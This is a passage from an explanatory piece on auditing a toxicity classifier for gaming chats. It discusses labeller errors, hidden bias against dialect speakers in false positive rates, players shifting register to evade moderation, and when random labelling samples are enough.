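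Labellers who don't know a community's language will make mistakes like the detector's. *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (2025) describes how GPT-3.5 flagged "the cancer lancer", a nickname for a character in the game Dota 2. A labeller who has never played could easily make the same mistake and confirm the false alarm. If experienced players overturn many more labels in one register than in another, that suggests the labellers don't know the register well. If the players also disagree with each other, the policy may be unclear. *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* found that the line between harassment and profanity was often ambiguous.

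An acceptable overall false positive rate can hide unfair treatment of people who speak a particular dialect. Suppose these speakers produce 10% of the harmless voice-chat turns, and the classifier flags 14% of their harmless turns but 4% of everyone else's. The overall rate is 5%, which meets the company's standard, yet these speakers receive 28% of the false alarms. Register scores won't reliably identify them, but the company can compare false alarms between game servers in different regions, check whose appeals succeed most often, and ask volunteers from the affected groups to contribute recordings.

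People may also choose a register to avoid the classifier. The audit sample won't show this, because it dates from before the deployment, when nobody had any reason to disguise threats in official prose. After deployment, the company should compare the abuse the classifier flags with the abuse players report. If reported abuse becomes more formal while flagged abuse doesn't, or if players switch style after a warning, some of them have probably learned which registers the classifier misses. Keeping the details of the weak registers private will only delay this.

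### When random labels are enough

The whole audit took nearly 4,000 labels. Labelling takes about 80 hours at 20 seconds per turn and a minute per report, with two people labelling each item. Setting up the tagger and writing the matched pairs takes additional time.

If the company had only needed to decide whether to use the classifier on incident reports at its old threshold, labeling a random sample of 1,000 reports would have been enough. The sample would have contained about 100 harmful reports, so the company could have estimated the recall of 0.30 to within 9 points and rejected the classifier at that threshold without measuring any grammar. The register audit also explained the failure, so the company could deploy the classifier on plain reports and knew what training data to collect.

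Labelling a random sample is also the better choice when harm is common, when the target text is all of one kind, or when the language has no reliable tagger. If people can read all the traffic, the company doesn't need a classifier. A register audit also can't help much when the main change is in the labelling policy.

Measuring register is most useful when harm is rare and the traffic is varied. A random sample of 1,000 voice-chat turns would estimate the false positive rate to within 2 points, but it would contain too few harmful turns to show much about recall. A company considering a dozen new uses for one classifier could also profile the register of all of them in a few days and decide which to label first. It should still label a small random sample from each, including those that look most like the training text.
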